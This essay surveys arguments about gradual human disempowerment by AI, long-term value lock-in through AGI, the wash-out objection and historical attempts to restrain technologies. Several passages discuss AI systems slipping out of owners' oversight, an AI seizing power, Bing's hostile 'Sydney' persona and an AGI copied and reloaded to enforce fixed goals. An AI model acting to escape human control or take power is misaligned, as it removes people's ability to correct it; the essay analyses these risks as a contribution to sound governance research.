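Kulveit and colleagues give an early example. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a volatile and hostile character called Sydney. News stories and users' posts about Sydney entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of text could then make other companies' models behave like Sydney. The harm was small and people did most of the spreading, so the example shows only that AI can help to preserve a cultural pattern that nobody planned.

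States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Governments funded by oil can often ignore their citizens, and one funded by taxes on AI companies might do the same. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials can use their judgement when a rule would be cruel, but automated police and offices might do neither. Elections could continue, but politicians would rely on AI to draft and interpret laws that had become too complicated for anyone to understand.

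We might hope that these systems would correct one another, as when a state regulates a harmful industry. But tobacco companies used their wealth for decades to influence both governments and public attitudes. Kulveit and colleagues also warn that each remedy can move the problem somewhere else:

| Remedy | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| The state shares out the wealth that AI produces | People depend on a state that no longer depends on them |
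| The state restricts harmful AI content | Rulers gain control over what people read and say |
| Voters get more power over the state | Whoever shapes culture can steer the voters |

The remedies are still useful. Universal income from a democratic government, for example, is much better than no income. But people can't judge a remedy by its effect on one system alone.

### Whether people could keep power without being needed

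Many people already have political power without doing paid work. Pensioners are the clearest case, since politicians compete for their votes and rarely dare to cut their pensions. But pensioners live among workers who expect to retire one day, and they have children who would object if the state abandoned them. If nobody worked, pensioners would no longer have workers as allies.

Institutions can also outlast the conditions that produced them. Acemoglu and Robinson point out that once a country is democratic, people build parties and unions that they will fight to keep. According to the Academy, all 27 countries that one data set counts as democracies in 1920 were also democracies in 2020. This comparison leaves out the years between, when several European democracies collapsed and returned only after a world war. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil, and it remained one afterwards.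 So citizens may need less leverage to keep democracy than to win it. Still, Norwegians went on working and paying taxes, so their case doesn't show what happens when a state no longer needs its people.

A vote is also worth less to people who have no other power. Even after freed people in the American South gained the vote, planters kept much of the old system of cheap labour through violence and laws that stopped workers from moving. Acemoglu and Robinson use this case to distinguish the power people have in law from the power they have in practice.

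People might also live on what they own. If pension funds and ordinary savers held shares in AI companies, they would receive the profits and go on spending. Kulveit and colleagues accept that this could keep people rich, but think their share of economic power would shrink. Suppose people own half of all wealth and spend 3% of it each year, while AI systems control the other half in practice and reinvest everything. If both halves earn the same return, people's share falls from 50% to about 5% in a century. They could be far richer than before and still have little influence over the economy.

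This assumes that the owners of the second half have lost control of it. If they can still sell their shares, replace the managers or switch the systems off, a few people hold the power, which is Garfinkel's worry. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose control because AI will work too fast and on too large a scale for them to oversee. Whether owners do lose control depends on how well they can check what their systems are doing.

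AI that faithfully serves its users could help citizens defend their interests by explaining laws, spotting misleading claims or negotiating for thousands of tenants at once. Automated soldiers that refuse to overthrow an elected government would be a better safeguard than human conscripts, who sometimes obey such orders. Kulveit and colleagues reply that making each AI do what its designers intend is not enough, since a system can carry out its instructions while society as a whole drifts away from human interests. A faithful adviser also can't create bargaining power for a client who has nothing to offer, and a company or a dictator could have faithful advisers too, probably better ones. So it matters a great deal whose orders automated soldiers and officials would refuse, and who decides this.

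Some critics doubt the first step of the argument for gradual disempowerment, which is that institutions serve people well now. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page studied 1,779 American policy questions from 1981 to 2002 and concluded that when a majority disagreed with the rich or with organised interests, it generally lost. This finding supports the critics, but it also makes the danger look worse, because if votes already have so little effect, ordinary people may owe more of their comfort to the value of their labour than they realise.

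### Whether the process is inevitable

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) accuses Kulveit and colleagues of technological determinism. Jedlička argues that in their scenario every feedback loop makes matters worse and society meets disaster without serious opposition, whereas real people interpret what is happening to them and fight back. Fear of AI could produce mass movements, new laws or violent conflict before the technology does much, just as a rumour can ruin a healthy bank. Countries would also respond differently, so some might turn back while others carried on.

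The criticism is partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues ask why people wouldn't notice the process and stop it, and answer that economic power will influence both the state and public opinion. But they say much less about how strong resistance could be while people still have jobs and can strike. Jedlička shows that events could take different paths, but not that any of them leads to lasting human control. Protest works best while workers and soldiers are still needed, so a movement that starts after they are no longer needed may have little leverage.

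Boix expects elections to correct the course in rich democracies, because politicians who ignore millions of angry voters lose office. He is more worried about poor countries with weak democratic institutions, where AI could take away industrial jobs and make surveillance cheaper. His optimism is most convincing if AI replaces most workers but still needs highly skilled ones. This is the less extreme of the two outcomes he considers, and the one he thought more likely in 2021.

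Rulers have sometimes blocked a technology because it threatened their power. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that this is why the elites of Russia and Austria-Hungary held back industry in the nineteenth century. Automation gives elites the opposite incentive, since it would free them from depending on workers. Most of the pressure to limit it would therefore have to come from the public.

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, citizens demand the vote because they know that their strength is temporary and that promises won't be kept once it fades. Workers who expect AI to replace them are in the same position. A promise of a generous income later is worth little if they will have no way to enforce it, which suggests that they would do better to use their present strength to win ownership, legal rights and control over automated police and armies. Kulveit and colleagues similarly call for ways to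 measure human influence, limit AI's influence and strengthen human control. They consider the danger substantial but not certain, and say that nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

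## Whether choices made now could shape the distant future

The wash-out objection holds that the effects of today's choices fade with time, so nobody can do much about the distant future. For example, if workers used their present strength to win ownership or legal rights, those gains would have to outlast that strength, and it is hard to believe they would last thousands of years. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), William MacAskill answers people who accept this objection but make an exception for extinction, because it is permanent. They conclude that anyone who cares about the distant future should try to keep humanity alive rather than try to improve the future it will have.

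In one sense, the effects of an action never fade. If you delay a stranger by a minute, you may change when she conceives a child, so a different child is born, and the differences spread through every later generation. Greaves and MacAskill accept in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021) that actual effects can last, and treat the objection that effects fade as a claim about what people can expect. If the delay is as likely to make the year 5000 better as worse, its expected effect on how good that year is will be zero, even if the delay changes that year a great deal.

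### How long an effect can last

Let r be the chance that something undoes an effect in any given century. The chance that the effect survives n centuries is then

(1 − r)ⁿ.

If r, the chance that an effect is lost in any given century, is 10%, the effect has a 35% chance of surviving ten centuries and almost no chance of surviving a hundred. If r is 0.1%, it has a 37% chance of surviving a thousand centuries.

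An effect also ends once the same thing would have happened anyway by then. Suppose reformers win a right that has a 5% chance per century of being lost again, and that if they had failed, someone else would have had a 5% chance per century of winning it. Their victory stops making a difference once the right is lost or someone else would have won it, so r is about 10%. A person who thinks industry would soon have ended slavery without the abolitionists believes r was high for this reason.

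Nobody knows what r is, and this uncertainty makes an effect more likely to last than the average value of r implies. Suppose there is a 90% chance that r is 10% per century and a 10% chance that it is 0.1%. The average is about 9%, and at that rate an effect would have less than one chance in ten thousand of surviving a hundred centuries. But its actual chance of surviving is about 9%, because there is a 10% chance that r is 0.1%, and in that case the effect has about a 90% chance of surviving. The wash-out objection therefore requires confidence, rather than just a suspicion, that r will stay high.

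History suggests that r has been high for most things people care about. MacAskill replies that a roulette ball is unpredictable while the wheel spins, yet it always settles in a slot. The comparison shows that past upheaval doesn't guarantee future upheaval, but to give a reason to expect society to settle, he needs to explain what would make r fall.

### What makes an event important

Lasting a long time is not enough to make an event important. MacAskill and colleagues combine persistence and contingency with a third quantity, significance. If an event makes some feature of the world last longer by ΔT, and the extra time adds value ΔV, then significance is ΔV/ΔT, the average value added per year. Multiplying the three gives the value of the event:

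ΔV = significance × persistence × contingency.

Compare a popular reform that would have come ten years later anyway with a minor constitutional right that owes half of its long life to the people who wrote it:

| | Significance | Persistence | Contingency | Value added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular reform | 10 a year | 100 years | 0.1 | 100 |
| Constitutional right | 1 a year | 2,000 years | 0.5 | 1,000 |

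The right does ten times as much good as the reform, although it does only a tenth as much each year.

The formula is true by definition, so the only difficulty is estimating the numbers. MacAskill and colleagues warn that multiplying the average estimates of the three factors usually gives the wrong average for their product. One reason is that when persistence is high, contingency is often low, and vice versa. Electricity, for example, has high persistence but low contingency, while neckties may be the reverse. To shape the distant future, people need to find something that could go either way now and will be very hard to change later.

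### How AI could preserve a set of goals

Lock-in combines high contingency with high persistence. In *AGI and lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) call a feature of the world locked in at a particular time if its long-run outcome is notably uncertain before that time and a much smaller set of outcomes has any real probability afterwards.

On this definition, a locked-in world can keep changing. For example, if either the United States or China came to dominate the world, its government might later change beyond recognition, but the distant future could still depend on which country had become dominant. The definition also covers cases where rulers could change course but never will. The terms "notable" and "much smaller" are matters of degree, so the definition has no sharp boundary, and lock-in is best understood as a very strong form of path dependence.

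Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI could preserve detailed goals and pursue them for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. As MacAskill retells the argument, a dominant power that wanted to keep some constitution for ever could do the following:

1. Train an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
2. Put this AGI in charge of the country, or build every military and police robot to obey the constitution.
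3. Store copies of the AGI in many places.
4. Reload the original from time to time, to check that the AI systems now doing the work still have the same goals.

It would be as if American judges could ask James Madison what he meant. Two countries could enforce a treaty the same way, as long as each could verify what the other's machines would do.

Copying makes the stored goals very hard to destroy. If each of ten copies has a 1% chance of being lost in a given year, and the losses are independent, the chance of losing all ten in the same year is 0.01¹⁰, or one in a hundred billion billion. A war or a shared design flaw could still destroy them together, so the real risk is far larger. Even so, earlier rulers had no comparable way to pass on exact instructions, and kings had to rely on their heirs.

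MacAskill describes other ways in which today's values might outlive their usual span:

- **Immortality.** Death has always removed rulers in the end. If Stalin had been able to upload his mind to a computer, he could have filled the government, the police and the army with copies of himself.
- **Designed minds.** A dictator has no need to watch citizens whom he has designed to be loyal. Even a free society might give each new generation the moral opinions of the day, and so lose the progress that comes from young people disagreeing with their parents.
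- **Self-modification.** A believer might make his own faith unshakeable, and his community might expect everyone else to do the same.

Whoever held power might also be less likely to lose it. New inventions have often upset the existing order, but a society that had discovered nearly everything would face few of them. Better forecasting would help its leaders avoid mistakes. Space settlement might spread power out and still make its distribution permanent, because if star systems are easy to defend, whoever claims them first can keep them. MacAskill thinks the race to claim them could begin early, since a few minutes or hours of the Sun's total output would be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy.

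People would probably try to use these powers. In 1209, Pope Innocent III began a crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. It killed about 200,000 of them, and by 1350 the sect had disappeared from Europe.

A government might be able to make its control permanent in stages. It could secure its power for 10 years, use that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If the government has a 5% chance of failing at each stage, it has a 60% chance of getting through ten stages, or over 10,000 years, and a 36% chance of getting through twenty, or over ten million years. But these figures hold only if the tenth stage, which lasts 5,120 years, is no riskier than the first, which lasts ten, and anyone who believes in wash-out will deny that.

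### How much could be settled this century

MacAskill estimates that the variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI taking power from humans. Variance measures how widely the possible values are spread. If V is the value of the long-run future and C is everything that happens this century, then

Var(V) = E[Var(V | C)] + Var(E[V | C]).

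Here E[Var(V | C)] is the uncertainty we should expect to remain in 2100, and Var(E[V | C]) measures how much this century's events change the future's expected value. On MacAskill's estimate, the second term is about a third of the total. If he is right, this century's events will narrow the range of possible futures and also make the future predictably better or worse. But we may still be unable to tell now which events to aim for.

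The one-third estimate is a judgement and doesn't come from a model. It depends heavily on AGI arriving soon and greatly speeding up technology. In 2025, forecasters on the site Metaculus gave AGI a 77% chance of arriving by 2045. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill put the chance of an explosion in AI capabilities beginning within ten years at over one in three. A third of the variance is also an enormous share for one century if civilisation lasts for thousands of centuries. MacAskill once argued that our era was very unlikely to be especially influential, though Mogensen (2022), in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, found his definition of influence ambiguous and rejected both his arguments.

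MacAskill also thinks extinction is less special than the wash-out objection allows. If humans died out and most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. If none did, he gives aliens about an even chance of settling this part of the universe. The region would then stay empty in only about a quarter of cases. If whoever replaced us were about as good as us, preventing extinction would be worth 75% less than it first appears. There is very little evidence for these guesses about evolution and aliens.

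His point about AI takeover is stronger because it doesn't require any such guess. An AI that seized power would probably build its own civilisation, so people who want to prevent a takeover for the sake of the distant future must believe that this civilisation would be worse than ours. Since that is a judgement about the quality of distant futures, they can't also claim that nobody can make such judgements.

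### Weak points in the case for lock-in

To lock in a particular future using an AGI, people would have to give it exactly the goals they intend, and nobody can yet do this reliably. If they failed, the AGI might preserve goals that no one had chosen. Unsolved alignment is therefore a serious objection to the idea that people could lock in a future on purpose, but a weaker objection to the idea that a future could be locked in at all.

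Even a perfectly loyal AGI would have to apply its constitution to things that the people who wrote it had never imagined. Reloading the original AGI would show how it interpreted the text, just as James Madison could give an opinion on social media if he were alive today. But nobody could know in advance what the AGI's interpretation would be, or whether the people who wrote the constitution would have liked the results.

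A reader of Forethought's newsletter asked what would happen if several immortal institutions had conflicting values. They might fight until one won, or natural selection might start again among them. MacAskill's argument depends on either one dominant power or a lasting defensive advantage, which are also among the conditions that could stop competition from deciding the future. He accepts that past defensive advantages, such as castles and trenches, were temporary, but replies that advanced technology could make one permanent. This is possible but unprecedented.

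Values could also drift while the same people stayed in charge. Someone who lived for 10,000 years might change her mind many times, and she would modify herself to prevent this only if she already valued certainty over learning. MacAskill agrees that a dictator might reflect and give up power, but thinks this unlikely because dictators can avoid hearing opposing arguments. A ruler's change of mind would also give everyone else little control, since their future would depend on what one person decided.

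These weaknesses make it doubtful that any particular plan for permanent control would work. But several quite different developments could still make r lower than it has been. The wash-out objection is therefore much weaker than it would be if people could still pass on their values only through laws, schools and heirs.

### Whether anyone could know what to choose

MacAskill suggests that the founders of the United States may already have shaped the distant future, if the country wins the race to superintelligence and builds their liberal values into institutions that AI enforces. Their influence would then last because of an invention they could not have foreseen.

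The philosopher Karl Popper thought that this kind of ignorance was unavoidable. His argument has three steps:

1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No one can predict scientifically what people will come to know.
3. So no one can predict scientifically the course of history.

The second step depends on the claim that no predictor, human or otherwise, can predict its own future results (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Karl Popper*). If a scientist could state today what she will discover next year, she would already have discovered it.

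Popper argued that astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead because the solar system is isolated, stable and repetitive, and that society is none of these. He also distinguished laws, which hold everywhere, from trends, which can stop when the conditions behind them change. Forecasts that extend a graph of computing power or moral progress rely on trends. Critics such as Hudelson reply that Popper never showed that laws of social development are impossible.

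Popper's argument works well against detailed prophecy, but steering the future requires less than that. He accepted conditional predictions, which have the form "if X happens, Y will follow." For example, we can predict that if everyone dies, people will make no more discoveries, without knowing what they would have discovered. A locked-in society would also be predictable in rather the way the solar system is, since neither rivals to the ruling power nor new discoveries would disturb it. Popper's reasoning therefore gives little support to the view that the future can't become fixed. It does suggest that whoever fixes it will do so while knowledge is growing fast and its consequences are especially hard to predict.

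In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney reviews research on forecasting. In the psychologist Philip Tetlock's study of political and economic experts, accuracy fell towards chance, but stayed above it, for forecasts about five years ahead. Tarsney knows of no collection of forecasts that look more than a century ahead, so nobody has measured how well people can foresee the effects of a policy over a thousand years.

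A related problem, which philosophers call cluelessness, is that we can't foresee the long-run effects of our actions. Saving a stranger's life might lead to a genocide in a thousand years, or prevent one. Greaves, in *Cluelessness*, considers this example harmless, because we have no reason to think either outcome more likely and can treat the two as cancelling out. *The Cluelessness Objection* explains why this reasoning doesn't help in harder cases, where we have systematic reasons to think an action good for the long run and others to think it bad. A treaty dividing up outer space, for example, might prevent a war, but it might also lock in a worse division than wiser people would have agreed on later. These effects aren't symmetrical, so we can't assume they cancel out.

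*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails, which would make the problem worse than Greaves thinks. Even if Greaves is right, most serious attempts to improve the distant future are more like the complex case of the treaty than the simple case of the stranger, because people choose them for their systematic effects.

### A test with numbers

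Tarsney thinks ignorance limits our influence over the distant future more than weakness does. An ordinary person who knew the probability of every outcome of every action could change that future by writing a book of instructions for world leaders, with enough new theorems and correct predictions to convince them to follow it.

To see how much ignorance matters, Tarsney compares two ways to spend $1 million. Public health programmes in poor countries would provide about 10,000 years of healthy life. Research on preventing extinction would raise the chance that civilisation survives the next thousand years. Tarsney deliberately makes this increase tiny. He assumes that if all of humanity worked only on survival for a thousand years, the chance would rise by one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so it raises the chance by p = 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

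The benefit lasts until some later event cancels it, either by destroying civilisation anyway or by producing a new one where ours would have died out. Let ρ be the number of such events expected per year. If people never leave the solar system, civilisation each year is worth about v = 600,000 times as much as the health grant. The value of the research, measured in health grants, is then roughly

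pv/ρ = 0.000000012/ρ.

The research is better only if ρ is below 0.000000012, or about one cancelling event every 80 million years. If people instead start settling other stars in a thousand years, at a tenth of the speed of light, the amount at stake grows roughly with the cube of time, and the research is better if ρ is below 0.000135, or one event every 7,400 years.

| Approximate chance of cancellation per century | Value of the research if people settle the stars | Value if they stay in the solar system |
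|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0003 health grants | 0.00001 |
| 1% | 3.3 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1% | 33,000 | 0.001 |
| 0.01% | 47 million | 0.01 |

At a rate of 0.1% per century, the research is tens of thousands of times better than the health grant if people ever settle other star systems, and hundreds of times worse if they don't. If they do, cutting the rate to a tenth of that can multiply the research's value by about 10,000.

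Tarsney chose most of these numbers to weaken the case for favouring the distant future. If the grant improved the odds of survival by one in ten billion, and the solar system later supported a hundred times as much well-being as Earth does now, the research would be the better option even without any space travel, as long as ρ stayed below 0.006. The model also counts every future happy life as equally valuable and ranks options by expected value, which many philosophers reject.

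Uncertainty about the numbers greatly strengthens the case for the research. Suppose there is only one chance in a thousand that people will settle the stars, and if they do, one in a thousand that the rate is as low as 0.01% per century. The research is still worth about 47 health grants, a millionth of 47 million. But the chance that both assumptions are true and this particular grant saves civilisation is only about 2 × 10⁻²⁰. Tarsney concludes that the case holds if we are willing to act on such small chances, but is uneasy about having to. People who ignore extremely small probabilities could reasonably choose the health programmes, unless they think the true probabilities are much larger.

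The model also applies to attempts to change values or institutions. Tarsney expects their effects to be less persistent than those of preventing extinction, because later generations can reverse a reform, or achieve it themselves if we fail. MacAskill's mechanisms are reasons to think these effects could become more persistent. The two disagree largely about the rate at which later events erase the difference a reform makes. Nobody has measured that rate, and even a modest change in it can affect the result more than almost anything else in the calculation.

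### What people can still steer

We can sometimes recognise that an outcome, such as extinction or a permanent global tyranny, would be both very bad and very hard to reverse. Avoiding such outcomes takes far less foresight than choosing the best future among millions of acceptable ones. But people trying to avoid them can still make matters worse. For instance, a government built to prevent extinction might become a permanent global tyranny.

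Popper's answer to ignorance was piecemeal social engineering, which meant pursuing one specific goal at a time and watching for unintended harm so that people could correct their mistakes. This approach suits reforms that later generations can undo, but it offers no way to correct a permanent mistake.

Greaves and MacAskill argue that the wash-out objection fails if even one option, available now or later, would have a large expected effect, which makes the objection hard to establish. They suggest researching what would help, or putting money into a fund that pays out when a good opportunity appears. But the fund also has to survive, and its value depends on future trustees sharing its purpose and on nobody settling the important questions before it pays out.

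Waiting is also hard to justify to people who distrust their rivals. As MacAskill notes, someone with the power to entrench liberal values might think it reckless to leave those values open to a future fascist takeover, and a fascist could reason the same way about liberals. Each would then have reason to act first, even if both would prefer to wait until they knew more.

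## What happened when societies tried to restrain technologies

People can wait until they know more only if they can hold a technology back in the meantime. Barnett and colleagues think societies can only delay or regulate a technology, unless it has good substitutes or pays off slowly. Drago objects that one can always decide afterwards how large an advantage was, so to test Barnett and colleagues' claim fairly, we should look at what people expected at the time. We should also distinguish between preventing a technology, delaying it, limiting who has it, and redirecting effort towards something else.

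### Nuclear weapons

In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under an international authority. The plan failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) collects lessons from the literature, including that rivals won't see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's technological lead.

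By 1963 Britain and France also had nuclear weapons, and President Kennedy feared that many other countries would follow. In *The President's News Conference* (1963), he said there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970, "unless we are successful", and 15 or 20 by 1975. During the 1960 election campaign he had spoken of 10, 15 or 20 by the end of 1964, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *JFK on Nuclear Weapons and Non-Proliferation* (2003).

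There are now nine. Together they had about 12,187 warheads in January 2026, by the estimate in SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), from a Stockholm institute that tracks armaments. Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn’t) States Proliferate?*, counts 31 countries that at least explored a weapons programme, 17 that launched one and ten that acquired deliverable weapons. (The tenth was South Africa, which dismantled its bombs around 1990.)

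Kennedy was giving a warning and may have overestimated how many countries wanted the bomb, so the gap between his numbers and today's nine nuclear-armed countries doesn't measure what restraint achieved. The main restraint is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and accept inspections. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu estimated that a country outside the treaty has a 6.65% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, and a member 1.14%. If those chances stayed constant, the chance of pursuing them at some point in twenty years would be about 75% for a country outside the treaty and 20% for a member.

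Part of this difference may arise because countries that never wanted a bomb sign the treaty gladly. *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, from the American think tank CSIS, expresses doubt that statistics can ever fully separate these countries from those the treaty held back. Fuhrmann and Lupu tried to do so by comparing countries that were about equally likely to join, but governments hide their nuclear ambitions. Of 13 statistical studies, six linked the treaty to less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no clear link.

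The history of individual countries gives better evidence that the treaty matters. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* points out that no country has produced a bomb while under the treaty's inspections. North Korea left the treaty three years before its first test. Iraq came close. In 1991 coalition forces found that it had a complete weapon design and about 36 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium; 25 kilograms is enough for a bomb. Inspectors then got wider powers to look for hidden sites. Some governments have also used force, as when Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007.

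Restraint therefore limited nuclear weapons without preventing them. Barnett and colleagues treat the bomb as their best example of failed restraint, and they are right that nobody stopped the great powers from building it. But dozens of countries could now build one and haven't, although the advantage is enormous. Barnett and colleagues could answer that an ally's protection reduces the need for a bomb, as American protection does for Germany. That is reasonable, but such protection comes from diplomacy and can disappear. Several European countries, including Germany, sought additional French and British protection in 2025, according to SIPRI. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons expired in February 2026.

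### Biological weapons

The United States gave up its offensive biological weapons in 1969 without waiting for other countries to do the same. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, banned developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons but did not set up inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and at about the same time began a huge secret expansion of its own programme, the largest any country has ever had, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*.

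Much of the work took place under Biopreparat, an agency founded in 1973 that claimed to make medicines. The Federation of American Scientists' *Biological Weapons* estimates that the whole programme employed 25,000 to 32,000 people at its peak. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* counts five military sites and nearly 50 institutes with civilian cover, and says the violation lasted nearly two decades.

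American intelligence suspected that the Soviet Union was still developing biological weapons after the Biological Weapons Convention took force. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat*, since declassified, reported no reduction in the work. Proof was harder to get, because any country with a large pharmaceutical industry has equipment and experts that could also make weapons. That difficulty remains. Radio Free Asia's *North Korea continues to pursue covert biological weapons program* (2025) reports that American officials accuse North Korea of running a national biological weapons programme.

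The Biological Weapons Convention limited biological weapons, in that no government now openly claims to have them, but it drove the largest programme, the Soviet Union's, into hiding. The idea that states give up a weapon when they have a substitute does not fully explain this. Both superpowers had nuclear weapons, which could do most of what biological weapons could, but only the United States gave up its biological weapons. The explanation leaves out that Soviet leaders could cheat with little risk that anyone would prove it.

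### Cloning and heritable gene editing

Scientists cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, and a Chinese team announced in 2018 that it had cloned monkeys by much the same method. No one is known to have cloned a person. Barnett and colleagues concede that this looks like a genuine counterexample, but argue that the gains would be slow and that only about one human generation has passed since cloning became feasible. A clone of a great physicist, for example, would need at least twenty years to grow up and might not choose physics. So restraint has prevented human cloning so far, but the prospect of such slow gains made restraint easy.

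Heritable gene editing makes changes to an embryo's DNA that its descendants can inherit. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Other scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Restraint has limited heritable gene editing but has not prevented it.

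Many laboratories have the skill to edit an embryo, and nobody could inspect them all. Few have tried, partly because the benefits come slowly and partly because parents can often avoid passing on a disease by having a clinic test their embryos. Researchers also get no fame from work they have to keep secret, and if they announce it, they may lose their jobs and go to prison, as He Jiankui did.

### Where substitutes come from

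In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which people used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer that protects life from ultraviolet light. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Later amendments extended this to a nearly complete ban, from 1996 in rich countries and from 2010 in the rest. Every member of the United Nations joined, partly because countries in the protocol restricted trade in these chemicals with countries outside it.

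Cheating was also easy to detect, because CFCs stay in the air for decades and anyone can measure them. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one CFC had unexpectedly risen. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

The Protocol redirected industry towards other chemicals, but those substitutes were partly a result of the restraint. In 1987 manufacturers didn't yet have good replacements for many uses, and the prospect of a ban gave them a reason to develop some. This seems to weaken the substitutes explanation, though Barnett and colleagues could fairly reply that chemists had good reason to think replacements were possible, whereas nobody knew of anything that could replace an atomic bomb.

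Coal, oil and gas were substitutes for nuclear power from the beginning. Italians voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, and Germany decided in 2011 to close its plants. American safety rules made plants about ten times as expensive to build, according to *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, which draws lessons from case studies by the research group AI Impacts. Restraint limited nuclear power in these countries, while France built dozens of reactors. Italy could stop because coal and gas were available, but France could have bought the same fuels, so their availability doesn't explain why it continued.

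AI Impacts also describes how restraint can strengthen itself. New technologies usually get cheaper by a constant fraction each time the total amount built doubles. If that fraction is 20%, then after n doublings the cost is

0.8ⁿ

of what it was at first, or about a third after five doublings. Nuclear plants seem to have followed such a curve until around 1970, when opposition and regulation slowed construction. With fewer plants, engineers learned less about building them cheaply and safely, and the high cost became another argument against them. In the stream comparison that Barnett and colleagues use, this barrier made the other channels deeper.

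### Machines and codes that crossed borders

Britain banned the export of textile machinery from 1774, and also forbade skilled workers to emigrate. Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, memorized the designs, left anyway in 1789, and soon had spinning machines running in Rhode Island. Others smuggled out drawings and parts. Parliament let workers leave from 1824 and ended the ban on machinery in 1843, by which time Europe and the United States had their own industries. The bans at most delayed the spread of the machines, and it is hard to say by how long.

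Britain, however, used the machines as fast as it could and tried only to keep them from its rivals, much as the United States now uses advanced AI chips while trying to keep them from China. Britain's failure shows how hard it is for a leader to keep a valuable technology to itself. It is weaker evidence about an agreement under which the leader would also hold back.

In the early 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition, so companies needed a licence to export it. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program, PGP, which quickly spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. In 1993 the government proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls while letting officials obtain the key, but hardly anyone bought it.

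Barnett and colleagues write that US efforts to restrict encryption collapsed within five years. This is true of the Clipper chip, but the main export limits lasted until 2000. Because of them, companies often sold foreign customers versions with 40-bit keys. A 128-bit key has 2⁸⁸ times as many possible values, which makes it far harder to guess. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted export-grade encryption, which attackers could exploit. The limits delayed strong encryption and weakened it for a while, but they couldn't stop people from copying software.

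### Comparing the cases

The ratings below are rough judgements about the situation when people were deciding whether to hold back.

| Technology | Advantage to adopter | Substitute | Capable actors | Verification | Gain arrives | Effect of restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Very large | An ally's protection | Few, later dozens | Fairly good | In years | Limited |
| Biological weapons | Uncertain | Nuclear weapons, for some | Many | Poor | In years | Limited, partly hidden |
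| Human cloning | Small | Ordinary reproduction | Many | Poor | In decades | Prevented so far |
| Heritable gene editing | Small | Embryo testing | Many | Poor | In decades | Limited |
| CFCs | Moderate | Yes, after some work | Few makers | Good | At once | Redirected |
| Nuclear power | Moderate | Coal, oil and gas | Dozens | Very good | In years | Limited in some countries |
| Textile machinery | Large | None close | Few, then many | Poor | In a few years | Delayed |
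| Encryption | Large | None | Very many | Very poor | At once | Delayed |

Encryption, textile machinery and cloning fit the substitutes explanation well. Nuclear power and CFCs fit it if we ignore where the substitutes came from and why countries chose differently. Nuclear weapons fit only half of the explanation, and the Soviet biological programme hardly fits it.

The most useful comparison is between nuclear weapons and encryption, because both offered a large advantage that nothing else fully replaced. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which inspectors can weigh and which takes a large plant to make, while encryption needs only a computer and a file. The substitutes explanation covers how badly people want a technology, but restraint also depends on whether others can detect and stop its production. This is only a plausible reading of eight cases. Even if each factor had just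 two values, there would be 32 possible combinations, so the cases in this table can't show which factor matters most.

Human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, are a harder case for Barnett and colleagues. AI Impacts estimates that covid vaccines might have arrived over a month sooner with such trials, which would have prevented many thousands of deaths and been worth billions of dollars, perhaps trillions. Nothing else could have made up for the lost time. Yet the first covid challenge trial came after regulators had approved several vaccines. The people who approve trials get blamed if a volunteer dies, but hardly anyone blames them for patients who die waiting for a vaccine.

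AI Impacts itself questions how strong the temptation was, because Pfizer and Moderna would have received little of this value. Barnett and colleagues can accept the case, since they write of advantages to "those who adopt" a technology. But the case adds a condition to their rule, because a technology can be worth trillions to the world without tempting anyone able to build it.

### Cases that leave no trace

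Two projects have tried to collect cases of restraint more systematically. Matthijs Maas, who studies law and AI, had at one point gathered about 160 candidates, though he says many need much more investigation. *Paths Untaken* (2022), which he published in Verfassungsblog, sorts a selection of them by cause. English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. The Soviet Union cancelled an early version of the internet. The physicist Edward Teller wanted to build a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but never did.

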